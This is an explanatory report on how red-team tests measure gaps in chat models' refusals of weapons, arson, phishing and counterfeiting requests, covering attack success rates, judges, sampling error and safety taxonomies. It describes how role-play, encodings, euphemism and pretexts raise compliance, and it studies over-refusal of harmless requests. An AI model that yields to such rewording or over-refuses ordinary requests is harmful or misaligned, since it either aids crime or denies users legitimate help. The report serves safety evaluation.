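# Weapons, Arson, Phishing and Counterfeiting: Gaps in What Multimodal Chat Models Refuse

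## What a compliance gap is and how it is measured

Multimodal chat models take images as well as text, and some also produce images. Their developers train them to refuse requests for harmful help. Researchers test this training by sending the models harmful requests from categories such as hate speech, fraud, weapons or self-harm. A model rarely refuses all categories equally well. It may refuse nearly every request for hate speech and still answer a good share of requests for help with fraud, a difference that a single average refusal rate hides. Whether weapons, arson, phishing and counterfeiting are weak spots of this kind, and whether they recur across models, has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on the method of measurement.

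Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful text prompts to 16 recent models and found that 77% of attempts ended in a message that did not do what the user asked. The figure was 95% for violent crimes but 47% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal guidance, so the average is a poor guide to either category. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a smaller gap between hate and fraud. In that study, 50% of 130 requests about hate and harassment were answered, compared with 69% of 121 requests about fraud and other non-violent crime.

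### How a model learns to refuse

A language model fresh from its first training simply continues text, and it will continue a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. Refusal comes from a later round of training. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with target answers and adjust it until it imitates the answers. Among the ordinary pairs they mix harmful prompts whose target answer is a refusal. A little goes a long way: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, puts the dose at about 5% refusal pairs for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the training objective as a weighted sum, where "loss" measures how far the model is from the target answers:

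total loss = α × (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts with helpful answers)

A larger α leads to more refusals but may make the model less useful. The harmful term sums over individual examples without grouping them by category, so a category with few examples contributes little to it.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain fine-tuning with training on written-out reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better responses over worse ones. Across three open models, the training method changed how the model computes a refusal internally. No method produced refusals that were spread over many components and correctable by small edits while also preserving general ability. Developers can also put a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests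 or responses, around the chat model. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) treats such filtering as the main alternative to training. A tester who gets no harmful answer can't always tell whether the chat model or the guard model stopped it.

A red-team test is a deliberate attempt to get harmful output. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as designing test cases that elicit a given behaviour from a target model, and supplies 510 such behaviours, 110 of which pair an image with text. In practice, a team collects prompts, labels each with a category and sends them to the model. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether each response is harmful.

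### What counts as a gap

A compliance gap is a harm category in which a model complies clearly more often than it does in other categories of comparable severity. Compliance means giving the harmful help that the user asked for, with or without a warning. Models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer anyway, so Li and colleagues graded responses by the help they gave. They also separated full from partial compliance. Of their 3,200 responses, 544 complied fully and 120 in part, so the overall compliance rate is 17% if only full compliance counts and 21% if partial compliance is included.

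A model has a compliance gap when it helps with some kinds of harmful request more often than others. For example, a model that helps with 2% of most harmful requests but 15% of phishing requests has a gap, even though its average compliance rate is low. A model that helps with half of the harmful requests in every category is dangerous but has no compliance gap.

A compliance gap is different from a jailbreak, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak disguises a request to get around a model's safeguards, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play or an encoding. The result is called an adversarial prompt, whereas a plain request states the harmful aim openly. A jailbreak that works equally well on every category raises all the compliance rates without creating a gap, and a gap can appear even with plain requests. The two do interact, since a category with little refusal training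 may also be the first to fail under attack, but they can't be told apart in a test that uses only adversarial prompts.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model declines a harmless request. A standard example, used in *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), is a model that mistakes a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) for one about violence. Over-refusal can make a category look better covered than it is. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on the harmless task of rewriting hateful text in civil language. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the time on one dataset and 32.5% on another that contained many more names of social groups. If a model tends to refuse requests that contain certain words, part of its good record on hate speech probably comes from reacting to those words. A fair comparison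 of categories would therefore include harmless requests on the same topics, to test whether the model can distinguish them from harmful ones.

A test that counts only harmful outputs also can't tell whether a model refused for safety reasons or lacked the knowledge to answer, a distinction drawn in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026). *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audits 200 non-harmful Chinese and Hindi answers from four small models. Genuine refusals made up 40% of them, while in 51.5% the model declined because of the language or produced nothing usable. In larger models, refusals made up 70% to 91% of non-harmful answers. A category that takes technical skill may therefore look safe in a weak model and unsafe in its more capable successor, even if both are equally inclined to refuse.

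### The attack success rate and what moves it

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a category *c* it is

ASR(c) = harmful responses in c ÷ attempts in c

Despite its name, the attack success rate can also be computed for plain requests. Each part of the formula depends on a decision that is easy to overlook, and two teams that decide differently will get different numbers from the same model.

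A measured compliance rate depends first on the prompts used. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with 400 unmodified HarmBench prompts, then with attacks that an evolutionary search had developed against each model. The unmodified prompts succeeded in 4.6% to 11.3% of cases, depending on the generation, and the evolved attacks in 12.3% to 33.7%. Both sets of figures are valid, but comparing a phishing rate from one kind of test with a hate-speech rate from the other is of little use.

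The number of tries per prompt matters just as much. Some studies send each prompt once, while others send it many times and count a success if any try succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize the second practice in detail in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They used 160 prompts on which an earlier study had reported a single-try success rate of 31% for the Llama 2 7B chat model. When they tried each prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes the output more random, the rate was 83%, without any sophisticated attack.

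Repeated tries can widen or narrow the gap between categories. Suppose a model complies with 1% of single tries in one category and 5% in another, a gap of four points. If every prompt gets 50 tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, in the first category and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, in the second. The gap is now 53 points. With 392 tries, the number in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, the rates are about 98% and almost 100%, and the gap falls to about two points.

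Refusal and compliance rates can be calculated from all attempts or only from those that produced a response the judge could grade. Li and colleagues report both for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model declined in its own words 110 times, which is 55% of the 200 prompts and 61% of the 179 gradable responses. It complied, fully or partly, 69 times, which is 35% of the prompts and 39% of the gradable responses. In the other 21 cases, a filter blocked the exchange or the judge failed to classify it. Subtracting the 55% refusal rate from 100% gives a compliance rate of 45%, which is too high because it counts those 21 cases as compliance.

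The choice of denominator can distort a comparison between categories if filters block more prompts in some than in others. Suppose a filter blocks 12 of 20 weapons prompts, and the model refuses four and answers four. The compliance rate is 20% of all attempts but 50% of gradable responses. Excluding blocked prompts could therefore make the category that the company guards most heavily appear to be its weakest. All attempts is the right denominator for measuring a user's chance of getting harmful help. Using only gradable responses is useful for studying the model without its filters, provided that researchers disclose the exclusion.

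The measured rate also depends on the judge, which decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The standard for success therefore varies, and eight judges that they applied to identical responses returned rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The least strict judges count any response without a refusal phrase as a success, while the strictest count only output that could plausibly hurt someone. A joke headline in reply to a request for fake news would be a success by the first standard but not the second.

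Non-refusal is a poor measure of harm, as Mitra's study shows. Its original version counted every non-refusal as a successful attack; the revised version counts a response only if the judge finds it both non-refusing and harmful. For the four Gemma generations, the non-refusal rates were 59.4%, 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9%, while the harmful rates were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%. Counting non-refusals thus overstated harmful success two- to threefold when Mitra tested attacks on the model they had evolved against, and six- to sixteenfold when he replayed them on other generations.

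The four generations ranked in the same order under the old and stricter counts. The category figures were more sensitive to the change. Copyright, for example, fell from 100% in every generation to between 16% and 34%. The stricter count is also uncertain, since a larger judge model confirmed only 34 of 46 harmful labels in a sample that Mitra audited.

A judge can also create a gap by making more mistakes in one category than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single-try test:

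expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate of harmful responses, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The paper uses this formula to compare models, but it also applies to categories. For example, suppose the true rate is 10% in both fraud and weapons, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses in each. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless fraud responses and 15% of harmless weapons responses, the measured rates are about 11% and 23%, a gap that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

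In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human annotator did not count as harmful. A simple phrase matcher identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The classifier sees only the response, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. The human annotator also used different standards for different topics. A response about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps, whether or not they would work, while a response about fake news had to have a plausible harmful consequence. That is a sensible rule for deciding what is dangerous, but it means that part of the measured difference between the two categories comes from the rule itself.

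### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a tester sends a model 12 requests for help with counterfeiting and gets four harmful answers, a rate of 33%. How well does that rate predict the model's answers to the next hundred such requests?

The textbook margin of error does badly here. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that it shrinks to zero width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, as though a model that refused 12 requests out of 12 had been proved to refuse always. The Wilson score interval avoids this. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

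centre = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )

For four harmful answers to 12 prompts, the centre is 37% and the half-width is 24 points, which gives an interval from about 14% to 61%. The data are therefore consistent with a model that helps with one counterfeiting request in seven or with three in five. With 40 harmful answers to 120 prompts, the observed rate is still 33%, but the interval runs from about 26% to 42%. It is roughly a third as wide with ten times as many prompts because precision grows with the square root of the number of prompts. Even with no harmful answers to 12 prompts, the interval includes true rates of up to 24%.

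Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the methods on simulated tests where they knew the true value. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained that value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They also insist that the parts of a benchmark be analyzed separately. Anyone looking for a gap with 200 prompts in 14 categories is therefore running 14 small tests.

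By this calculation, the difference between hate and fraud in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* is more than sampling noise. The intervals for the share of requests answered are about 42% to 58% for hate and harassment and 60% to 77% for fraud, and they do not overlap. In the same breakdown, 57% of cyber requests were answered, but there were only 37 of them, and the interval of about 41% to 71% includes the observed rates of both other categories. These intervals account for sampling error but not judge error, and they are too narrow when several of the prompts are near-copies of one another.

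### Why the worst category is often bad luck

Readers of a results table tend to look at the worst row. When each row covers only a few test cases, they will often mistake chance variation for a compliance gap.

If a model complies with exactly 20% of harmful requests in each of 14 categories, it has no compliance gap. But if a tester sends only 10 prompts per category, each category has about a 12% chance of showing four or more harmful answers, and the chance that at least one category does is about 84%. That category would have an apparent compliance rate of 40% or more, at least twice the true rate. In about 80% of such tests, at least one category will show no harmful answers. The contrast between the two could look like quite convincing evidence of a gap. With 100 prompts per category, the chance that any category reaches 40% is below one in ten thousand.

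These sizes are realistic. Li and colleagues started from a core of 10 prompts per category, and for some models fewer were usable. Their weapons results include percentages such as 57% and 89%, which suggest seven and nine graded responses.

The effect is old and appears wherever people rank groups of unequal size. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes a map of kidney-cancer rates in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural, and so are those with the highest, because few people live in them and a single death can move a county from one end of the list to the other. Someone who looked only at the lowest rates could easily credit clean air. Wainer found the same pattern in Pennsylvania, where small schools were over-represented among both the 50 best and the 50 worst reading scores. By then, foundations had spent heavily on splitting up large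 schools because so many of the top schools were small.

Statisticians call the resulting exaggeration the winner's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) analyses for experiments that pick the best of several treatments. The winning estimate has usually benefited from chance, so it overstates the true value. In the same way, the harm category that tests worst usually looks worse than it is. If the tester in the example wrote new prompts for the category that showed 40%, the rate would most likely fall back towards 20%.

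### When a gap counts as recurring

A claim that a category is a recurring gap applies to models in general, so it needs more evidence than one row of poor results in one table.

A tester needs enough prompts to detect a gap. By a conventional calculation (a 5% risk of false alarm, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it takes about 80 prompts per category to tell a rate of 20% from one of 40%, and about 290 to tell 20% from 30%. Those figures assume that the tester named the suspect category in advance. If the tester picked the category because it had the worst result, they should confirm the gap with new prompts.

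The gap must appear in several models, preferably from different developers. Counting the rows in a table can overstate how many models were tested. The study by Li and colleagues lists 16, but only 12 are distinct, because four appear both with and without a reasoning mode. Successive versions of one model are not a safe substitute for a variety of models, but comparing them can show whether a gap persists. In Mitra's data, the most exploited category changed between Gemma generations, so a weakness in one release may be gone in the next.

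A gap must also appear in more than one test set, because flaws in a set of prompts affect the results of every model tested on it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts mentioned earlier, which the original study had written as violations of company policies, 10 to a category. In the political category, they judged one prompt a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. In the adult-content category, some prompts only asked for tips on using dating apps. Many models will answer such questions, as they should, and their agreement then looks like a recurring gap when it actually results from the choice of prompts. Using two test sets does not solve this if their prompts come from a common source.

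The categories being compared must also be similar in severity. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* notes this problem in its own figures, since the requests a model answers may be milder than the ones it refuses. A useful model will answer more requests in a fraud category made up of vague questions about persuasion than in a weapons category made up of requests for building plans. The fix is simple but tedious. People who have not seen the responses rate each prompt for the harm a full answer could do, and researchers then compare prompts with similar ratings. Without that step, the gap between the 47% refusal rate for specialised advice and the 95% rate for violent crimes may reflect only the difference in severity between a risky medical question and a plan to hurt someone.

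## The four categories and where safety policies place them

Testing for a compliance gap in arson requires a rule for what counts as arson. The rule has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject and settle which class a borderline request belongs to. Safety researchers write such rules into a taxonomy, which lists harm categories and defines each one.

One widely used taxonomy comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) reprints the taxonomy's definition of non-violent crime, under which a response may describe such crimes or contain information about them but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. This distinction works reasonably well for all four categories here. For example, it permits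 a history of forgery but not a template for a fake banknote. However, a sufficiently detailed description of a crime can also enable someone to commit it.

Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, label intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) separately from content (harmful material that appears in the conversation). Only intent is present if a user asks for a fraudulent email and the model refuses, and only content if a retrieved document brings harmful material into an innocent conversation. They apply both labels to the whole conversation, because a user can work towards a harmful answer through a series of harmless-looking questions.

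### Weapons

Harmful help with weapons means help making, modifying, obtaining or hiding a weapon, or using one against people. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), a family of small guard models, divides the subject into six labels: firearm acquisition, weapon modification, improvised weapons, explosive devices, ammunition or ballistics, and concealment.

Many ordinary questions touch the same subjects. A museum description of an eighteenth-century musket gives its maker, its calibre and roughly how the lock worked, and nobody could build a gun from it. Hunters ask about ballistics, and parents ask about safe storage. But a curator's questions can move from what a deactivated rifle is to how to make it fire again. The curator's museum work is then little reason to answer, because the instructions would work for anyone who owned such a rifle.

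Other cases are hard because they depend on facts outside the conversation. The AILuminate definition covers "illegal manufacture of firearms", and the one in Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, covers "producing unlicensed firearms". Whether a home-built rifle is illegal or unlicensed depends on where the builder lives and what permits they hold, information a chat model usually doesn't have.

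Conventional weapons, such as firearms and knives, should be counted separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A CBRN weapon could kill far more people, so a developer may accept wrongly refusing many chemistry questions in order to block one answer that would help someone make such a weapon. Developers also use special tools to block CBRN requests. Berlin and Swanda describe earlier work in which researchers used a written rulebook for CBRN alone to generate training data for a dedicated guard model. A chat service could therefore block nearly every CBRN request and still answer a fair number about firearms, a difference that a single "weapons" rate would not show.

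### Arson

Arson is the deliberate and unlawful burning of property. Technical knowledge matters less for arson than for weapons, because most adults already know how to light a fire, and lighting a campfire can involve the same steps as setting fire to a neighbour's shed. A question about fire becomes a request for help with arson when it involves a target or something only an arsonist needs, such as a way to make a deliberate fire look accidental.

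Arson is easy to recognise only when the user states the aim. A model that refuses any request that mentions burning will refuse a camper trying to light wet wood and a farmer who wants to burn a field of stubble.

Fire investigators are a harder case because they need to know what traces a deliberate fire leaves, and an arsonist could use the same knowledge to avoid leaving them. It seems fine for a model to explain in general how investigators work, but not to advise on how a particular fire could escape their notice, even if the user claims to be an investigator.

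Fiction is usually easier to judge than it looks, since a novelist can write a convincing arson scene without giving a working method, but it still causes disagreement. When Berlin and Swanda gave several models the same one-paragraph definitions, fiction without a real target was among the content flagged. Their longer definitions explicitly exclude such fiction.

Arson ranges in severity from a burning litter bin to a fire in an occupied block of flats, so the arson rates from two test sets may not be comparable.

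### Phishing

Phishing uses messages or web pages that imitate a trusted source to obtain passwords, payment details or money. Harmful help includes writing the message, building the imitation page and selecting the victims. Explaining the warning signs or checking an email that worries a user is legitimate.

A request for a staff-training simulation is harder to judge than one about a campfire. A company sends its own employees a fake phishing email to find out who clicks on it. The email has to be convincing to be useful, so it can be as harmful as a real one in a thief's hands, even if the user's intent is entirely good. An invented sender and a landing page that explains the exercise suggest training, while a real bank's name and a form that stores passwords suggest theft, but none of these details proves who is asking.

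Berlin and Swanda describe two more borderline cases. Phishing messages often rely on a threat, such as an imminent account closure, which made them look like harassment. A revised definition of harassment moved phishing and fraud threats to non-violent crime. The other case was scam-baiting, in which someone plays along with a fraudster to waste the fraudster's time. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, classified it as help with crime. When Nano and the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about a conversation, Nano had flagged too much 93% of the time.

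### Counterfeiting

Counterfeiting means making imitations of money, documents or branded goods that are meant to pass as genuine. A model gives harmful help when it explains how to copy the features people check, where to get materials or how to distribute the fakes.

Making prop money for a film is legitimate but close to counterfeiting. The notes only have to look right on camera for a second or two, so they don't need to fool a shopkeeper who handles them, as counterfeits do. A model can safely help with notes of the wrong size, or with an invented portrait and a printed notice that they are props. A request for matching paper or a watermark is for details the camera couldn't see. The case is harder if the model also produces images, because it then makes the note itself.

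Cashier training has the same dual use as fire investigation, because the features a cashier should check on a banknote are also the ones a forger has to copy. But central banks publish lists of these features, so refusing to repeat them protects very little.

Branded goods raise a different difficulty because people may not regard counterfeiting them as a serious offence. There is some evidence of this for piracy, a similar offence. Berlin and Swanda gave four annotators a definition of non-violent crime that listed intellectual property theft and piracy. Three of the four still did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases, which they attribute to the annotators' own sense that piracy "isn't really crime". By analogy, people might well dismiss fake handbags too, including the people who write refusal examples for training. The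 analogy probably doesn't extend to fake banknotes.

### Where the taxonomies put them

Taxonomies differ in how finely they divide this material. Berlin and Swanda reprint the definitions of non-violent crime from four of them: AILuminate, Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API (a service that screens text for developers) and AEGIS, from the chip maker Nvidia. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test set of harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation, has a newer and finer list of 26 classes.

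The table compares these short definitions. Where a definition does not mention a category, the table gives the class that seems closest.

| Taxonomy | Conventional weapons | Arson | Phishing | Counterfeiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (MLCommons) | Illegal firearm manufacture, under non-violent crimes | Named, under non-violent crimes | Not named; closest are fraud, scams and cybercrimes, under non-violent crimes | Not named; closest is fraud, under non-violent crimes |
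| Llama Guard 3 | Unlicensed firearm production, under non-violent crimes | Named, under non-violent crimes | Not named; closest are fraud, scams and hacking, under non-violent crimes | Not named; closest is fraud, under non-violent crimes |
| AEGIS | Own class, shared with chemical and biological weapons | Not named; closest is criminal planning | Not named; closest is criminal planning | Not named; closest is criminal planning |
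| OpenAI Moderation API | Procuring a weapon, grouped with violent illicit acts | Not named; closest is illicit acts | Not named; closest is illicit acts | Not named; closest is illicit acts |
| MultiBreak, by Song and colleagues | Own class, shared with illegal drugs | Not named; could be property offences, violence or general crime | Own class, with credential theft | Not named; could be intellectual property, economic crimes or scams |

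Llama Guard 3 follows the MLCommons list, so the first two rows are nearly the same taxonomy. Both have a "non-violent crimes" class that covers arson, unlicensed firearms and fraud, along with theft, drug offences, labour trafficking and hacking, and a separate class for weapons of mass harm. Both class arson as non-violent for convenience, although fires kill people. A result for "non-violent crimes" therefore averages over arson, vandalism and fraud.

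"Weapons" also covers different things in different rows. AEGIS groups guns with biological agents and chemical weapons. Song and colleagues give chemical and biological threats their own class but put conventional weapons with banned substances, so their weapons result is partly about drugs. In the taxonomy of Stepanov and Smechov, weapons and explosives come under violence and physical harm, while weapons of mass destruction form a top-level class with 67 detailed labels. Comparing weapons rates across these taxonomies therefore requires checking which requests each rate includes.

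Finer classes still leave some requests hard to place. In MultiBreak, the phishing class covers identity theft and financial loss through phishing or credential theft, and the scams class covers deceiving victims into giving up money or sensitive information. An email faked to look like it came from a bank meets both definitions. No class mentions arson. Presumably, a fire in an empty warehouse would count as a property offence, alongside piracy, and a fire meant to kill someone would count as violence. Counterfeiting would also be split between classes, with handbags under intellectual property and banknotes perhaps under economic crimes.

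Song and colleagues created MultiBreak's 26 classes by pooling harmful requests from existing datasets and having language models consolidate the labels. If the earlier datasets had no label for arson, the models had none to work from. An omission can pass from one test set to the next in this way without anyone deciding on it.

### How much the wording of a class matters

Berlin and Swanda tested how much the choice of definition changes the labels. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of the same category: the four published ones, their own paragraph and their own long rulebook. They then compared these six sets of labels and a set of human labels in pairs. The pairs disagreed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime.

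The second range is surprising, but copyright probably explains much of it. If about 100 of the 392 conversations concern piracy, or roughly 255 per 1,000, two definitions that differ on whether piracy counts as non-violent crime could disagree on most of those 100. The experiment therefore shows that the boundaries of the class are unstable, but not that definitions disagree as much over phishing or arson.

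Three annotators with the full rulebook also failed to reach a unanimous verdict on intent in about 301 of 1,000 conversations on non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three language models. Some annotators followed their intuition or filed a conversation only under a related class, such as financial harm, even though the scheme allowed them to mark it as non-violent crime too. The same habit would keep phishing prompts out of a phishing class whenever the scheme also had a fraud class. The models' greater agreement helps consistency, but all three can still give the same wrong label.

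### What developers forbid

The four categories might also appear in usage policies, which are rules for customers that have some influence on training. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers often filter training data to remove content that would break their policies. It also quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes training the model to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice".

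OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). They also prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", which covers phishing without naming it. They don't name arson or counterfeiting either. Arson falls under the ban on "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", though the examples that follow are malicious cyber activity and intellectual property infringement. Fake branded goods would come under the same clause, while fake money fits better under "illicit activities, goods, or services".

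According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, Anthropic used to ban help with weapons, explosives and dangerous materials in general terms, and then added high-yield explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons by name. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a later text that says users may not "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons". A further clause covers high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons. Because "illegally" qualifies only "acquire", the first clause, read literally, forbids help with designing a gun even where building one is lawful. This makes it stricter than the AILuminate and Llama Guard 3 definitions.

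These schemes place explosives in different categories. Anthropic groups high-yield explosives with CBRN, and OpenAI does much the same in its abbreviation, whereas Stepanov and Smechov list building explosive devices beside firearms. A request about a home-made bomb could therefore count towards conventional weapons in one set of results and towards mass harm in another.

An earlier Anthropic policy listed both scams and phishing under abusive or fraudulent content. In 2025, Anthropic added a section on malicious attacks on computers and networks, and said it would continue to support work that strengthens security, such as looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. According to ConductAtlas, a further update, effective 12 November 2026, adds a Cyber Verification Program for dual-use research. Verification addresses the problem with the staff-training email, where nothing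 in the text shows who is asking.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about that case. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), written for a product that acts on the user's behalf, forbids using the agent to "defraud, scam, spam, or mislead others". A phishing exercise misleads the employees who receive it, though only temporarily and for their employer's benefit. OpenAI's general policy allows case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, but a small firm that wants to test its ten employees is unlikely to apply for one.

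### What a missing class hides

Omitting arson from a usage policy has different consequences from omitting it from a benchmark. OpenAI can still act against a user who plans an arson attack, because its policy's general clauses cover it. But a benchmark with no arson class reports no separate result for arson. A model could answer every arson request in the set, and the report would show only a somewhat worse figure for property offences or non-violent crime. The smaller arson's share of that broader class, the less it affects the figure. These proportions also matter in explaining why some categories get fewer refusals.

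The same omission can affect training. Stepanov and Smechov had a language model write 30 harmful prompts for each label in their taxonomy, and these prompts became the starting point for their guard model's training data. A subject without its own label would therefore get examples only if they turned up under another label.

Their taxonomy also has a branch for safe content, with 24 detailed labels covering topics such as defensive cybersecurity and harm prevention. This branch supplies examples that mention a dangerous subject without being harmful. A list of harms only, like the one in MultiBreak, has no category for the campfire or the museum label, so a test built on it can't detect over-refusal.

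Omissions also spread through reuse. Berlin and Swanda point out that HarmBench sorts its prompts under seven broad labels without stating the boundaries between them. They trace those prompts into Promptfoo and Garak, two open-source tools for testing models. Companies that run the HarmBench tests in those tools inherit its categories, whether or not they match the harms the companies care about.

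A dataset with no class for arson or counterfeiting may still contain prompts about them, and a researcher with access to the raw prompts and responses can pick these out and calculate a compliance rate. Usually the limit is the number of prompts. About 100 of the 392 HarmBench conversations are about piracy, which leaves fewer than 300 for every other kind of harm. Telling a compliance rate of 20% from one of 40% takes about 80 prompts, more than a quarter of those remaining. In a set of that size, a reliable result for arson would almost certainly require new prompts as well as new labels.

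## What models answer when asked plainly

SimpleSafetyTests, a 2023 prompt set, treated physical harm, illegal items and scams as separate areas. These areas are still too broad to show how often models help with a particular crime, because a result for scams averages phishing with fake invoices and other frauds. Larger tests since then have much the same limitation. They give a fair idea of how often models help with crime in general, but a poor idea of how often they help with arson or counterfeiting.

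### Direct and indirect wording

The best data on how wording affects compliance come from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model rewrite them, so that each existed in three versions:

- The indirect version only implies the aim, for example through a euphemism, a fictional frame or an innocent-sounding pretext.
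- The direct version names the act in neutral language.
- The blunt version adds the intent, the victim or the fact that the act is illegal.

Two more language models checked that the three versions asked for the same thing, and two people checked a sample.

Google's Gemma-4-31B received each version eight times. Claude Opus 5 judged the responses, and a request counted as answered if at least one of the eight complied. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%). A second model, Qwen3-32B, complied more often but followed the same pattern, answering 4%, 18% and 74%.

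Only the direct and blunt versions are plain requests. The study breaks down results by category only for the indirect wording, so the category rates quoted earlier don't show how Gemma responds to plain requests.

Gemma answered 17% of the direct requests from Aegis 2.0, 17% of those from HarmBench and only 3% of those from StrongREJECT. A category drawn mostly from Aegis could therefore look several times worse than one drawn from StrongREJECT, regardless of subject. With indirect wording, the rates were much closer, at 57%, 54% and 49% respectively.

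Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. To test whether the softer requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer, two automated graders judged the answers against the original request. For 297 of the 344 (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. The overall rates are based on eight tries, so they are higher than a user who asks once would find.

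### Violent and non-violent crime

The table gives Gemma's results for the indirect requests. The 95% intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the published shares.

| Category | Requests | Answered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and non-violent crime | 121 | 69% | 60–77% |
| Cyber | 37 | 57% | 41–71% |
| Other | 21 | 57% | 37–76% |
| Violence and weapons | 122 | 52% | 43–61% |
| Misinformation | 79 | 51% | 40–62% |
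| Hate and harassment | 130 | 50% | 42–58% |
| Illegal goods and drugs | 91 | 42% | 32–52% |
| Sexual content | 46 | 37% | 25–51% |

Gemma answered fraud requests about 20 points more often than requests in the other seven categories combined, where it answered about 49% of 526. That difference is too large to blame on chance, even after allowing for fraud being singled out as the worst of eight categories. Violence and weapons, at 52%, is almost exactly average. But the fraud category also includes other non-violent crime, and the table doesn't show how much of the category is phishing.

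In a much larger test, models also gave more help with non-violent crime. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, built 5,747 requests from Chinese and American criminal judgments. A language model turned the facts of each case into a first-person account, usually of a crime the user was planning, and added a question, such as one about tools, accomplices or a false excuse to give afterwards. GPT-4o judged the responses of ten models, including its own, and counted a response as safe only if it gave no help. Its safety verdicts matched those of human raters in 97% of the Chinese cases checked and 99% of the American ones.

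The models often helped with these requests. GPT-4o responded safely to 57% of the requests in each set. On the American set, the rate of safe responses ranged from 25% for Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Wang and colleagues compared violent with non-violent crime for two models in each legal system. The confidence intervals they report imply these differences:

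| Model and legal system | Extra help with non-violent crime |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, China | about 13 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, China | about 15 points |
| GPT-4o, United States | about 8 points |
| o3-mini, United States | about 6 points |

All four differences are statistically significant, but they may reflect the severity of the crimes more than whether they were violent. In the Chinese set, where the judgments include the sentence, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both gave safer responses as sentences got longer. If non-violent crimes tend to carry shorter sentences, a model whose responses depended only on the seriousness of the crime would produce the same split. Showing a compliance gap requires comparing violent and non-violent crimes of similar severity, which these two groups don't provide.

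Other features of the requests mattered about as much. In the American set, o3-mini gave safe responses about 17 points less often when the user wanted a false excuse than when the user wanted help with the crime itself. That gap is nearly three times the model's gap between violent and non-violent crime. In the Chinese set, GPT-4o was about 6 points less safe when the user claimed to be elderly rather than young. Not all the requests are plain, since in some the user asks for a crime novel or a legal document instead of advice.

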